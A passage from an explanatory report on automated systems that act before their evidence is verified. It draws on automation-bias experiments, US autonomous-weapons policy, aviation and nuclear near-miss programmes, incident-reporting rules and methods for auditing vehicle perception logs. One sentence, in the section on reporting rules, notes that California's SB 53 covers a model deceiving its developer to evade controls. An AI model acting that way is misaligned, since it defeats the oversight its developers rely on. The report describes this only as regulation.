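
| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
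| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists had the scans in front of them, so they did not lack evidence. Training in AI may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed an AI course diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%.

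These experiments made errors far more common than they would be in a well-tested system, and the participants knew that no patient or aircraft was at risk, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real control room. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) came closer to the military task by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were somewhat reluctant to follow it, while people with a little knowledge trusted it too much. However, the participants were members of the public, not trained crews.

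Repeated false alarms can have the opposite effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten volunteers responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. When few alarms are true, someone with this habit would miss most of the real events. In the earlier example, only 99 of about 10,000 alarms were real, so a person who responded to a random 1% of them would catch about one of the 99.

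Wickens and colleagues (2009), however, found no sign that more false alerts made US air traffic controllers respond less, even though almost half of their collision alerts were false. Controllers can look at the aircraft on their own radar displays, which probably helps them judge each alert separately.

### The US rule on autonomous weapons

In the United States, the main policy on this question is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them clear information about the system's status. The Gettysburg's crew lacked that information when the ship's IFF failed.

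The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks under an operator's supervision. The exemption is understandable because such attacks leave little time for a person to choose each target, but they also leave the operator little time to check the system's classification. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In 2019, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

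The text may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no update appears to have been published. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people use "autonomous weapons" for systems with very different degrees of human control. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

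### What a person adds

A person checking a machine's classification improves the decision only by bringing in new evidence, and the amount of that evidence can be estimated. This explains how Petrov's case can support human checks while the Patriot crew's can support scepticism about them. Petrov knew something about attacks that the satellites could not measure, whereas the Patriot crew had little to go on beyond the machine's label and a missing reply.

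In the earlier example, waiting for one more reading reduced the expected loss from 30 to 7.2, and the delay added 5. Now suppose that the reading is a person's judgment, and that the person simply repeats the machine's label in 80% of cases. The expected loss then falls only to 25.4, and the delay brings it to 30.4, slightly more than the 30 expected from acting at once. Waiting for the person increases the expected loss whenever they repeat the label in more than about 78% of cases.

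Having people judge the evidence before they see the label can reduce such repetition. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs like this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the computer only explained its suggestions, but they liked the most effective designs least.

Forming a separate judgment also takes time, and a crew with 54 seconds may not have enough. Such a crew needs the independent evidence on the screen before the object appears, including a list of friendly aircraft still in the air and a clear warning if the IFF is not working.

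## What near-miss reporting has taught other fields

The second missile that the USS Gettysburg fired was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines and nuclear regulators have collected reports of such events since the 1970s, and psychologists have studied how people judge them. Their work is useful here because most premature actions also do no harm and so never appear in accident records.

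### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington through cloud and turbulence. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a controller told the crew, "you're cleared for a VOR/DME approach to runway 12", an approach flown by radio beacon. The aircraft was at 7,000 feet, about 44 nautical miles from the beacon. The captain thought the clearance let him descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude printed on the chart for a point six miles from the beacon. The controller expected him to stay higher until he was closer. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

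The captain had evidence against his first interpretation. According to the NTSB's report on the crash, about three minutes after the clearance he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet on one route to a point still ahead of him. He discussed this with his crew and again decided that the clearance allowed 1,800 feet. About half an hour earlier, another airline's crew had received an approach clearance without an altitude, asked the controller for the minimum, and landed safely. The captain could have checked his interpretation with a similar radio call.

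Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They landed normally and discovered the error only when they looked at the chart again. The TWA aircraft hit the mountain about 125 feet below the altitude it was aiming for, so the United crew may have escaped by a small margin.

The crew used an anonymous reporting programme that United had started that January. The airline asked several other pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It concluded that neither its procedures nor those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, needed to change. It warned its pilots and spoke to the Dulles tower, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

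TWA had also seen the danger and told the FAA in July 1970 that unclear approach clearances were potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December but cancelled the notice the following June. The problem was therefore partly that action on reports did not last. Part of the problem was also a lack of reports. Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

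### How a report becomes an alert

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975 and asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to handle the reports (*From There to Here, With Your Support*, in the programme's newsletter, CALLBACK, 1996). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays for it and grants immunity.

One alert from 2023 concerned the holding pattern, the loop that waiting aircraft fly, at a radio beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed it turning in different directions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the steps that a report goes through:

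1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends the report, and ASRS stamps it with the date.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
3. The analysts combine it with other reports of the same event and decide which reports need a full analysis.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
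5. ASRS removes the identifying details, returns the strip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
6. The finished record goes into a public database.

In the Gipper case, an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. ASRS could not have ordered the correction itself. By the end of 2023, it had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports.

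A report can identify a pilot even without a name, for example if it mentions an unusual aircraft at a small airport. Analysts with flying or air traffic control experience therefore decide case by case which details to remove and which ones other crews need, according to NASA (2021). They have to phone the reporter with any questions before removing the identifying details, because nobody can contact the reporter afterwards.

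Under this immunity, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

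A machine logs its actions whether or not anyone is granted immunity, but its manufacturer decides who sees the log, and a report could lead to a recall, a lawsuit or bad publicity. A programme for automated systems could protect the engineers and operators who report a premature action while still requiring the company to fix the fault. United's warning reached its own pilots but not the TWA crew who made the same mistake next. A programme for automated systems would likewise have to send warnings to competitors, because their machines may use the same kind of sensor or rule.

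### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was flying a charted route that passed under the approach to that runway. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, directly over the river's east bank, would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. Farther from the bank, the gap was smaller. Controllers relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

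NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) includes counts of earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, when airliners made 944,179 takeoffs and landings there.

| Horizontal distance less than | Vertical distance less than | Encounters | Share of takeoffs and landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 400 feet | 15,214 | 1.6% |
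| 600 feet | 400 feet | 210 | 0.02% |
| 1,500 feet | 200 feet | 85 | 0.009% |

The report gives the last share as 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%. The largest figure includes flights whose pilots could see each other and passed as planned, because radar data do not show whether pilots had each other in sight. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are stronger evidence of danger.

The radar data existed before the collision, but nobody used them to track such encounters. An automated FAA system did flag 874 encounters in the area as risky between June 2022 and May 2025, four months after the collision. The FAA's reviewers judged these mostly by whether someone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision.

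Other organisations had only part of the evidence. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance computer that can order the pilots to climb or descend, but it gives no such orders below 900 feet during a descent, partly to limit needless alarms. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required pilots to report these orders, so its rule did not cover conflicts close to the ground, where the collision happened. The Army's near-miss system held no reports from the area, and a helicopter crew could trigger an order in an airliner without learning of it.

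Between February 2020 and February 2025, collision-avoidance computers on aircraft issued 13.9 climb or descend instructions per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with 21.7 nationally. The lower rate did not reflect the danger at one crossing, where aircraft flew at an altitude at which the computers issued no instructions. Fleet averages could mislead a robotaxi company in the same way if most premature actions happened at a few junctions.

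Controllers from the airport's tower had identified the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, and members later recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground where aircraft might collide. The NTSB's probable cause for the collision included the failure to review the available data and to act on recommendations.

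There is some evidence that better feedback would have helped. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering orders in airliners. The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved.

A company with automated vehicles could likewise define "premature action" before reviewing any events. It might count every case of hard braking that began before a second sensor confirmed the obstacle. Reviewers then could not dismiss a case just because the obstacle turned out to be real. The company would also need to name someone with the power to change the software and to require an answer to each proposal, which the controllers' group in Washington never got.

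### Scoring a near miss at a nuclear plant

Some of the 15,214 encounters near Washington were more dangerous than others, and counting them doesn't show which deserved attention first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to rank events at nuclear plants. It began shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), although a review group had recommended it the year before.

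Analysts estimate how likely an event was to end in core damage, given what had already gone wrong. In a risk model of the plant, they treat the failures that occurred as certain. They give equipment that worked its usual probability of failing, because it might have failed on another day.

They use one of two measures:

- For an event that disturbs the reactor, such as a loss of power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, P(core damage | event).
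- For equipment that was faulty or unavailable for some time, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and a significant precursor if either is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³). Significant precursors are rare. One was the 2002 case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

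A disturbance's score must also be at least as high as what the same plant would get for a standard disturbance, a permanent loss of both the main water supply to the steam generators and the condenser that normally removes the reactor's heat (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

On 21 March 2024, a large transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to half of the safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. The system that controls water flow to the steam generators also failed to adjust properly, so operators had to reduce the flow by hand.

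The analysts modelled a reactor shutdown with the second transformer out of action and put the probability of core damage at six in a million. This was above the general threshold but below the 18 in a million for Waterford's standard disturbance, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant that July scored four in a million but did count. The number of precursors at each plant is therefore a poor guide to which plant came closer to an accident, and the scores are more useful.

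Scoring near misses also shows how much they differ in risk. The programme identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, carried about 65% of the total risk.

The programme uses inspection findings as well as reports from plant operators. In 2024, operators filed 165 reports, of which analysts examined 24 in detail and classified nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding that no operator had reported.

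One event that the analysts screened out closely resembles the cases in earlier sections. In December 2023, electronic noise from a failed circuit card sent a false signal that closed a steam valve at the Hatch 2 reactor in Georgia, disabling an emergency cooling system for about four hours. The analysts did not calculate a score because the outage was so short.

Four hours is about 1/2,200 of a year, so an unrelated emergency was unlikely in that time. This reasoning would fail if the conditions that produced the false signal also made an emergency more likely. On Mars Polar Lander, for example, the landing sequence probably produced the false touchdown signal.

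### Scoring a premature action

The nuclear method can be adapted to a premature action that did no harm. The missing verification is the failure, so the analyst treats it as certain. The label may have proved right, or nobody may have been in the way, but the system could not have known either when it acted. The analyst therefore uses the probabilities as they stood at that moment:

score = P(label is wrong | evidence at the time) × P(serious harm | wrong action)

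The figures below are invented, and all three events ended without injury.

| Event | Label wrong | Serious harm if wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A battery launches an interceptor on one radar's track | 5% | 50% | 0.025 |
| A robotaxi pulls over after an unchecked impact label | 2% | 10% | 0.002 |
| A car brakes hard for a shape that may be a plastic bag | 60% | 0.1% | 0.0006 |

The car's label was by far the most likely to be wrong, but it scores lowest because needless braking rarely hurts anyone. The launch scores highest, even if the interceptor destroyed a real missile.

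Scores can also be added up to give the expected number of harmful events. In the hypothetical system from the first section, 950 of 1,000 premature actions were based on correct labels, and one in ten of the others led to harm. Each action scores 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, whether or not its label was right, and the total is five. If only 700 of the 1,000 labels were right, each action would score 0.03. Engineers who regularly checked a sample of labels could see this increase before the accidents happened.

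The NRC's second measure suits faults that last for some time. The Gettysburg's identification equipment was broken before the two jets came near. An analyst could have estimated how much the fault raised the probability of shooting down a friendly aircraft each day it lasted, even if the crew didn't fire.

The hardest choice is what to treat as luck. Suppose the road behind the braking car was empty. If the software checked its rear sensors before braking, the empty road was part of its decision, and the score should be close to zero. If it didn't check, the empty road was luck, and the analyst should score the event as if there had been the usual amount of traffic. Analysts have to set these rules before they look at individual events, or they will be tempted to give the system credit for luck.

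The scores will also be less reliable than those for nuclear plants. Engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, but a classifier's stated confidence can be badly wrong, especially in unfamiliar conditions. If each score in the table could be wrong by a factor of three, the two lower events might swap places, but the launch would still rank first. The scores are therefore accurate enough to decide what to investigate first, but not to prove that a system is safe.

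### How people judge a lucky escape

People tend to draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In one of two experiments on this published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study how organisations make decisions, asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to evaluate a fictional project manager. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped investigating a possible design flaw and launched an uncrewed spacecraft.

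All participants read about a manager's same careless decisions on a spacecraft mission, but the ending varied. Some read that the mission had gone well. Others read that a flaw had caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because of where the sun happened to be. The rest read that the sun's position had led to the loss of the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

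In the other experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through a dust storm that might break a wheel. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. They were more likely to drive than the others, even though both groups had the same information about the probability of damage.

It can be reasonable to take comfort from survival. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that storms break a wheel 10% or 40% of the time, so the estimated risk is 25%. After three storms without damage, the 10% figure is more plausible, and the estimate falls to about 17%. But if the driver already knows the risk is 40%, three undamaged trips are no reason to lower it. They would happen by luck about 22% of the time, and the risk in the next storm is still 40%. The rover experiment was closer to this second case.

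The participants judged imaginary missions, so the effect may be weaker among people responsible for a real one. It also depends on how people describe the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people took more risks when they saw a past escape as a disaster that had not happened, but became more cautious when they saw it as one that had almost happened, for example because a tree had fallen on a neighbour's car.

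The wording of an incident report could therefore affect how engineers respond to it. An event reported as "The interceptor destroyed the missile" sounds like a success, but the danger is clear when the same event is reported as "The battery launched without the second radar's confirmation and would have fired in the same way at an airliner."

### Can near misses show how often things go wrong?

Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often something happens, because a pilot has to notice the event, think it important and take the time to write it down. The public ASRS database contains 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan National from 1988 to 2024, fewer than one a year. The NTSB also cites radar data from 2018 to early 2025 that show 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two of the helicopter routes, or about 67 a year. The gap somewhat exaggerates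 the under-reporting, because ASRS fully analyses only some of its reports, and pilots who had each other in sight had little reason to file one.

Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%. The pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop does not mean that flying became safer. A rise can be good news if it means more people trust the programme.

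Reports are still valuable for explaining events. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that accident investigators often have to work backwards from incomplete facts, whereas incidents are frequent and the crews are alive to describe them. In April 2024, for instance, a pilot approaching Reagan National reported a helicopter about 300 feet below that controllers had not warned the crew about. The pilot suggested timing approaches so that aircraft did not cross paths with helicopters. Radar data could have shown the distance between the two aircraft, but not the lack of a warning or the pilot's suggestion.

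Operators of automated systems can use logs to measure how often near misses occur and ask people to help explain them. A robotaxi can record every hard stop, so its operator can calculate the number per million miles without relying on voluntary reports. A passenger or remote assistant may know why a particular stop was dangerous.

Researchers and safety managers also disagree about whether near misses and accidents occur in a fixed ratio. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers used this to argue that reducing small incidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. Critics reply that nobody can check his original records and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones.

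The Washington figures support the critics. The one collision followed 85, 210 or 15,214 encounters, depending on the distances used to define an encounter, so none of these ratios is a general rule.

Relying on a ratio could even make an automated system more dangerous, because a carmaker could lower its near-miss count by raising the threshold for braking, which would make the system miss more obstacles.

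A near miss is useful if it could have become the accident had one or two circumstances been different, even if near misses and accidents don't occur in a fixed ratio. The United crew's descent passes this test because a slightly lower altitude could have killed them, but a car braking gently for a shadow on an empty road hardly does.

### Which near misses companies must report

The main rules for automated vehicles and AI mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

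| Rule | What companies must report | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful AI models | One kind is |
| OECD reporting framework | Nothing, because it is voluntary | They can be recorded as hazards |

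The Standing General Order, which NHTSA amended in June 2025, covers crashes that cause injury or property damage. If a robotaxi swerves around a false obstacle and narrowly misses a cyclist, the order does not require anyone to report it. NHTSA received Cruise's reports of conflicts with pedestrians only because it had opened an investigation. The order would have covered at most the five collisions among those conflicts.

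The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition excludes a malfunction that could have killed somebody but did not. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. When they do, the duty to report serious incidents will not cover military systems, and the EU regulates cars and aircraft mainly under separate laws.

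SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it does not cover a typical car's perception software. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. If this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, even if nobody has been hurt.

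The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. A premature action that caused no harm would be a hazard. The framework gives governments a common format for such records but does not require anyone to supply them. Volunteers and researchers supply some, and a public database of AI incidents now includes the false ShakeAlert warning.

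Some other fields already require reports of near misses. EU law on medical devices defines a serious incident as one that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health. A defibrillator malfunction that nearly killed a patient could therefore be reportable even if the patient was unharmed. In the United States, air traffic controllers must report any suspected loss of the required distance between aircraft. Between March 2013 and March 2024, they filed 90 such reports about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near Reagan National Airport.

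## Finding premature actions in logs and tests

Reporting rules help only with events that somebody has noticed. A premature action that ends well usually goes unnoticed, so engineers have to search for it in the machine's records. For each action, they need to know what evidence the system had received by the commitment point and what the object later turned out to be.

### What to record

A log that records only the final label and the action omits their timing. If a car's brakes took effect a tenth of a second before another sensor confirmed a pedestrian, its log would look the same as the log of a car that had waited for confirmation.

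| Record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Labels | Every label the object received, with the probability of each class and the time |
| Evidence | The readings behind each label, with the time of measurement and the time of arrival |
| Verification | The rule in force and the moment the system met it, if it did |
| Order | The time the computer sent the command, the label it used, and any cancellation |
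| Commitment point | The time, and how engineers worked it out |
| Action | What the actuators did |
| Verified label | The label assigned afterwards, and the evidence for it |

Each reading needs two times because processing takes a while, so a measurement made before the commitment point may reach the planner after it.

Engineers have to calculate the commitment point, after which the software can no longer cancel an action. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond to a command, the commitment point comes 0.2 seconds after the command. The log should also include cancelled commands, because they show which corrections arrived in time.

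The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that on 24 June the United Nations adopted rules for fully autonomous vehicles that require, among other things, data recording and continuous monitoring. The rules take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That would cover most emergency braking, but a recording triggered only by first contact would have missed the Cruise car's final stop, 8.8 seconds after contact.

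If a vehicle saves images only when it crashes, there will be no images of a premature action that doesn't end in a crash. For an audit, the vehicle has to record every irreversible action, and it should also save random samples of ordinary driving.

### The search algorithm

With such a log, the search runs as follows:

1. List every order for an irreversible action, including cancelled orders.
2. For each order, find the label the planner used (L) and the commitment point. If the software cancelled the order before that point, mark it "called off".
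3. Keep only the readings that had arrived by the commitment point, and check whether they met the verification requirement.
4. Relabel the object using readings from after the action or cancellation. This gives the reference label (R). If the readings cannot settle the question, write "unresolved".
5. For each action that went ahead, flag a *wrong label* if L and R call for different actions.
6. Flag *thin evidence* if the system had not met its requirement by the commitment point.
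7. Flag a *late revision* if the system replaced L after the commitment point with a label that calls for a different action.
8. Give a person all the flagged events and a random sample of the others.

Only the thin-evidence flag identifies a premature action in the strict sense, and it does so even when the label was right. The other flags reveal weaknesses in the requirement. They also work for a system that has no requirement, such as the one that made the Cruise car pull over.

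### A worked example

Suppose a company runs automated vans whose cameras label objects. A van may brake hard only if the label has a probability of at least 90% and the lidar confirms it. The company treats hard braking as irreversible once it starts, because the vehicle behind may be too close. The brakes respond 0.2 seconds after an order. Times in this invented log are measured from the commitment point, so negative times come before it.

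| Event | Label used | Probability | Lidar confirms | Later label in the van | Reference label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian | 97% | −0.3 s | Unchanged | Pedestrian | No flag |
| B | Pedestrian | 96% | −0.1 s | Unchanged | Steam | Wrong label |
| C | Pedestrian | 71% | +0.4 s | Unchanged | Pedestrian | Thin evidence |
| D | Vehicle | 93% | −0.3 s | Plastic bag at +0.3 s, vehicle again at +0.6 s | Vehicle | Late revision |
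| E | Pedestrian | 64% | Never | Plastic bag at +0.5 s | Plastic bag | All three flags |
| F | Cyclist | 94% | −0.2 s | Pedestrian at +0.3 s | Pedestrian | No flag |
| G | Pedestrian | 68% | Never | Shadow at −0.05 s | Shadow | Called off |

Nobody was hurt, so an accident database would contain none of these events. Comparing labels with the reference would find only B and E among the actions that went ahead. It would miss C, in which the van braked for a real pedestrian even though the evidence did not meet the van's rule.

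Event B met the rule and was still wrong, because the steam reflected enough laser light for the lidar to confirm an object. The company needs a better rule, not stricter enforcement. In D, braking was correct, but the van's software then classified a real vehicle as a bag for 0.3 seconds. If that error had come half a second earlier, the van would have cancelled the order. Event F gets no flag because the van should brake for either a cyclist or a pedestrian. The team that maintains the classifier should still see it, since similar changes in classification erased the woman's tracking history in Tempe.

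The earlier score for premature actions helps rank the results. If needless hard braking causes serious harm one time in 1,000, E scores 0.36 × 0.001 = 0.00036 and C scores 0.00029. The two vans' actions were almost equally risky, although only one label was right.

### Where the reference label comes from

A van on the road has to label an object from what its sensors have recorded so far. Software that runs after the trip can also use later frames, in which the object may be closer or no longer hidden. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), an early example, labels objects from whole lidar sequences and compares the results with human labels.

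Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues (2026), in *MotionSync*, describe a tracker with a separate offline pass. The tracker first runs forwards, as it would in a car. The offline pass then starts at the last frame and works back, correcting each position in turn:

corrected(k) = online(k) + gain × (corrected(k + 1) − predicted(k + 1))

Here k is the frame number, and the gain determines how much of a later prediction error carries back to the earlier frame. If a car disappears behind a lorry and reappears farther left than predicted, its estimated path behind the lorry also shifts left. Other steps fill gaps and remove or relabel objects whose lidar points do not fit their class. On held-out data from the KITTI driving dataset, the offline steps reduced breaks in tracks from 449 to 68 and identity swaps between objects from 68 to 15. The offline steps never alter the online result, so an auditor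 can compare the two versions.

A reference label based on the whole recording can repeat an early mistake, because it reuses the readings behind the first label. Suppose those readings wrongly favoured "pedestrian" by 99 to 1, and later ones favour "shadow" by 20 to 1. Together they still favour "pedestrian" by about 5 to 1, so the reference label would also be "pedestrian". The algorithm therefore relabels the object using only the later readings.

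Even then, the reference can share the online system's errors, because both depend on the same sensors and often on the same detector. A smudge on a lens remains in later frames. Ahuja and colleagues write that refinement "cannot manufacture detections it was not given", so a pedestrian the detector never finds is missing from both versions.

The reference can also contain errors. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in widely used datasets. Annotators had fitted the boxes to lidar points without allowing for when the laser hit the car. A lidar sweep takes about 100 ms, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels three metres in that time. A 2.5-metre error could place a car in the wrong lane during an audit. *Object Detection Benchmarks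 are Incomplete* (2026) reports missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes in benchmark labels. In KITTI, most of these errors involve small objects.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) warns that even rare reference errors matter in a large search. Suppose the online label and the reference are each wrong once in 1,000 events, independently. A million events then produce about 2,000 mismatches, and the reference is wrong in about half of them. A person should therefore check flagged events before anyone changes the software, preferably with evidence from another source, such as a roadside camera.

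Sometimes the action destroys the evidence needed to check the classification. An interceptor may leave only wreckage, so the auditor needs radio records and flight plans. The auditor should keep unresolved cases in the total, since leaving them out would make the system look more accurate than it is if it misclassifies difficult cases more often.

When no source is reliable enough to serve as the reference, an auditor can estimate accuracy from how often several sources agree. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) applies this method, which comes from medical testing, to a commercial lane-keeping system. Suppose three sources each answer "dangerous" or "harmless". Sources 1 and 2 agree on 82% of events, and each agrees with source 3 on 74%. Accuracies of 90%, 90% and 80% would produce exactly these figures:

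0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

In this simple form, each source must be better than chance and equally accurate on dangerous and harmless events, and the sources' errors must be independent. If the sources share a fault, they agree more often and all look more accurate than they are.

### Rules for labels that change

Some checks can run while the machine is working. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) propose model assertions, which are short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and score the severity of apparent errors. One assertion looks for vehicles that flicker in and out of a video. Another compares lidar boxes with camera boxes. A third, for heart recordings, flags a diagnosis that changes and then changes back within 30 seconds.

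The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each of six assertions and found that 88% to 100% were real model errors, depending on the assertion. Even if all 50 alarms in a sample were correct, the assertion's overall share of false alarms could plausibly be as high as about 6%. Some of the errors had confidence scores near the top of the range, so a search for low-confidence labels would have missed them. The evaluation does not show how many errors the assertions missed.

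A flicker assertion would probably have flagged the changing labels in Tempe, but it would have missed the side-impact label in San Francisco, which never changed. An assertion for that case could compare the recorded side of an impact with the position of the object the car had just braked for.

Temporal logic expresses such rules more formally, with exact terms for "always", "until" and "within one second". *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. In one KITTI sequence, a detector broke the rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame. The method also revealed inconsistencies in public reference labels, so auditors can use it to check those labels too.

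A strict rule against changing class would also penalise corrections. For premature actions, a more useful rule is

always (an irreversible action starts → a second sensor confirmed its label within the past 0.5 seconds)

This rule refers only to the past, so software can check it before releasing the action. Getting reliable facts from an image, such as "a pedestrian is ahead", is harder. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) estimates these facts with a conformal guarantee, which held in tests on Waymo driving data. After one calibration, its monitors can check any rule built from a fixed set of timed statements. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead apply rules directly to a network's internal numerical representation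 of an image. They tested this on robots that handle objects, so their results are weaker evidence for vehicles.

### When both sensors miss the same object

A disagreement alarm sounds when one sensor detects an object and another does not. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from the nuScenes dataset.

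| Distance | Both detect it | Only one detects it | Neither detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% |

The alarm would go off for 31.0% of the objects, but not for the 31.2% that both detectors missed. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, the share missed by both would be about 21%. The excess suggests shared causes, such as distance or another object blocking the view.

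These figures count each object separately in every frame and treat a badly placed box as a miss, so a tracker that combines frames could do better. The proportions would also change with other detectors. Still, an alarm that relies on disagreement is weakest at long range, and a fast car needs a reliable label while the object is still far away.

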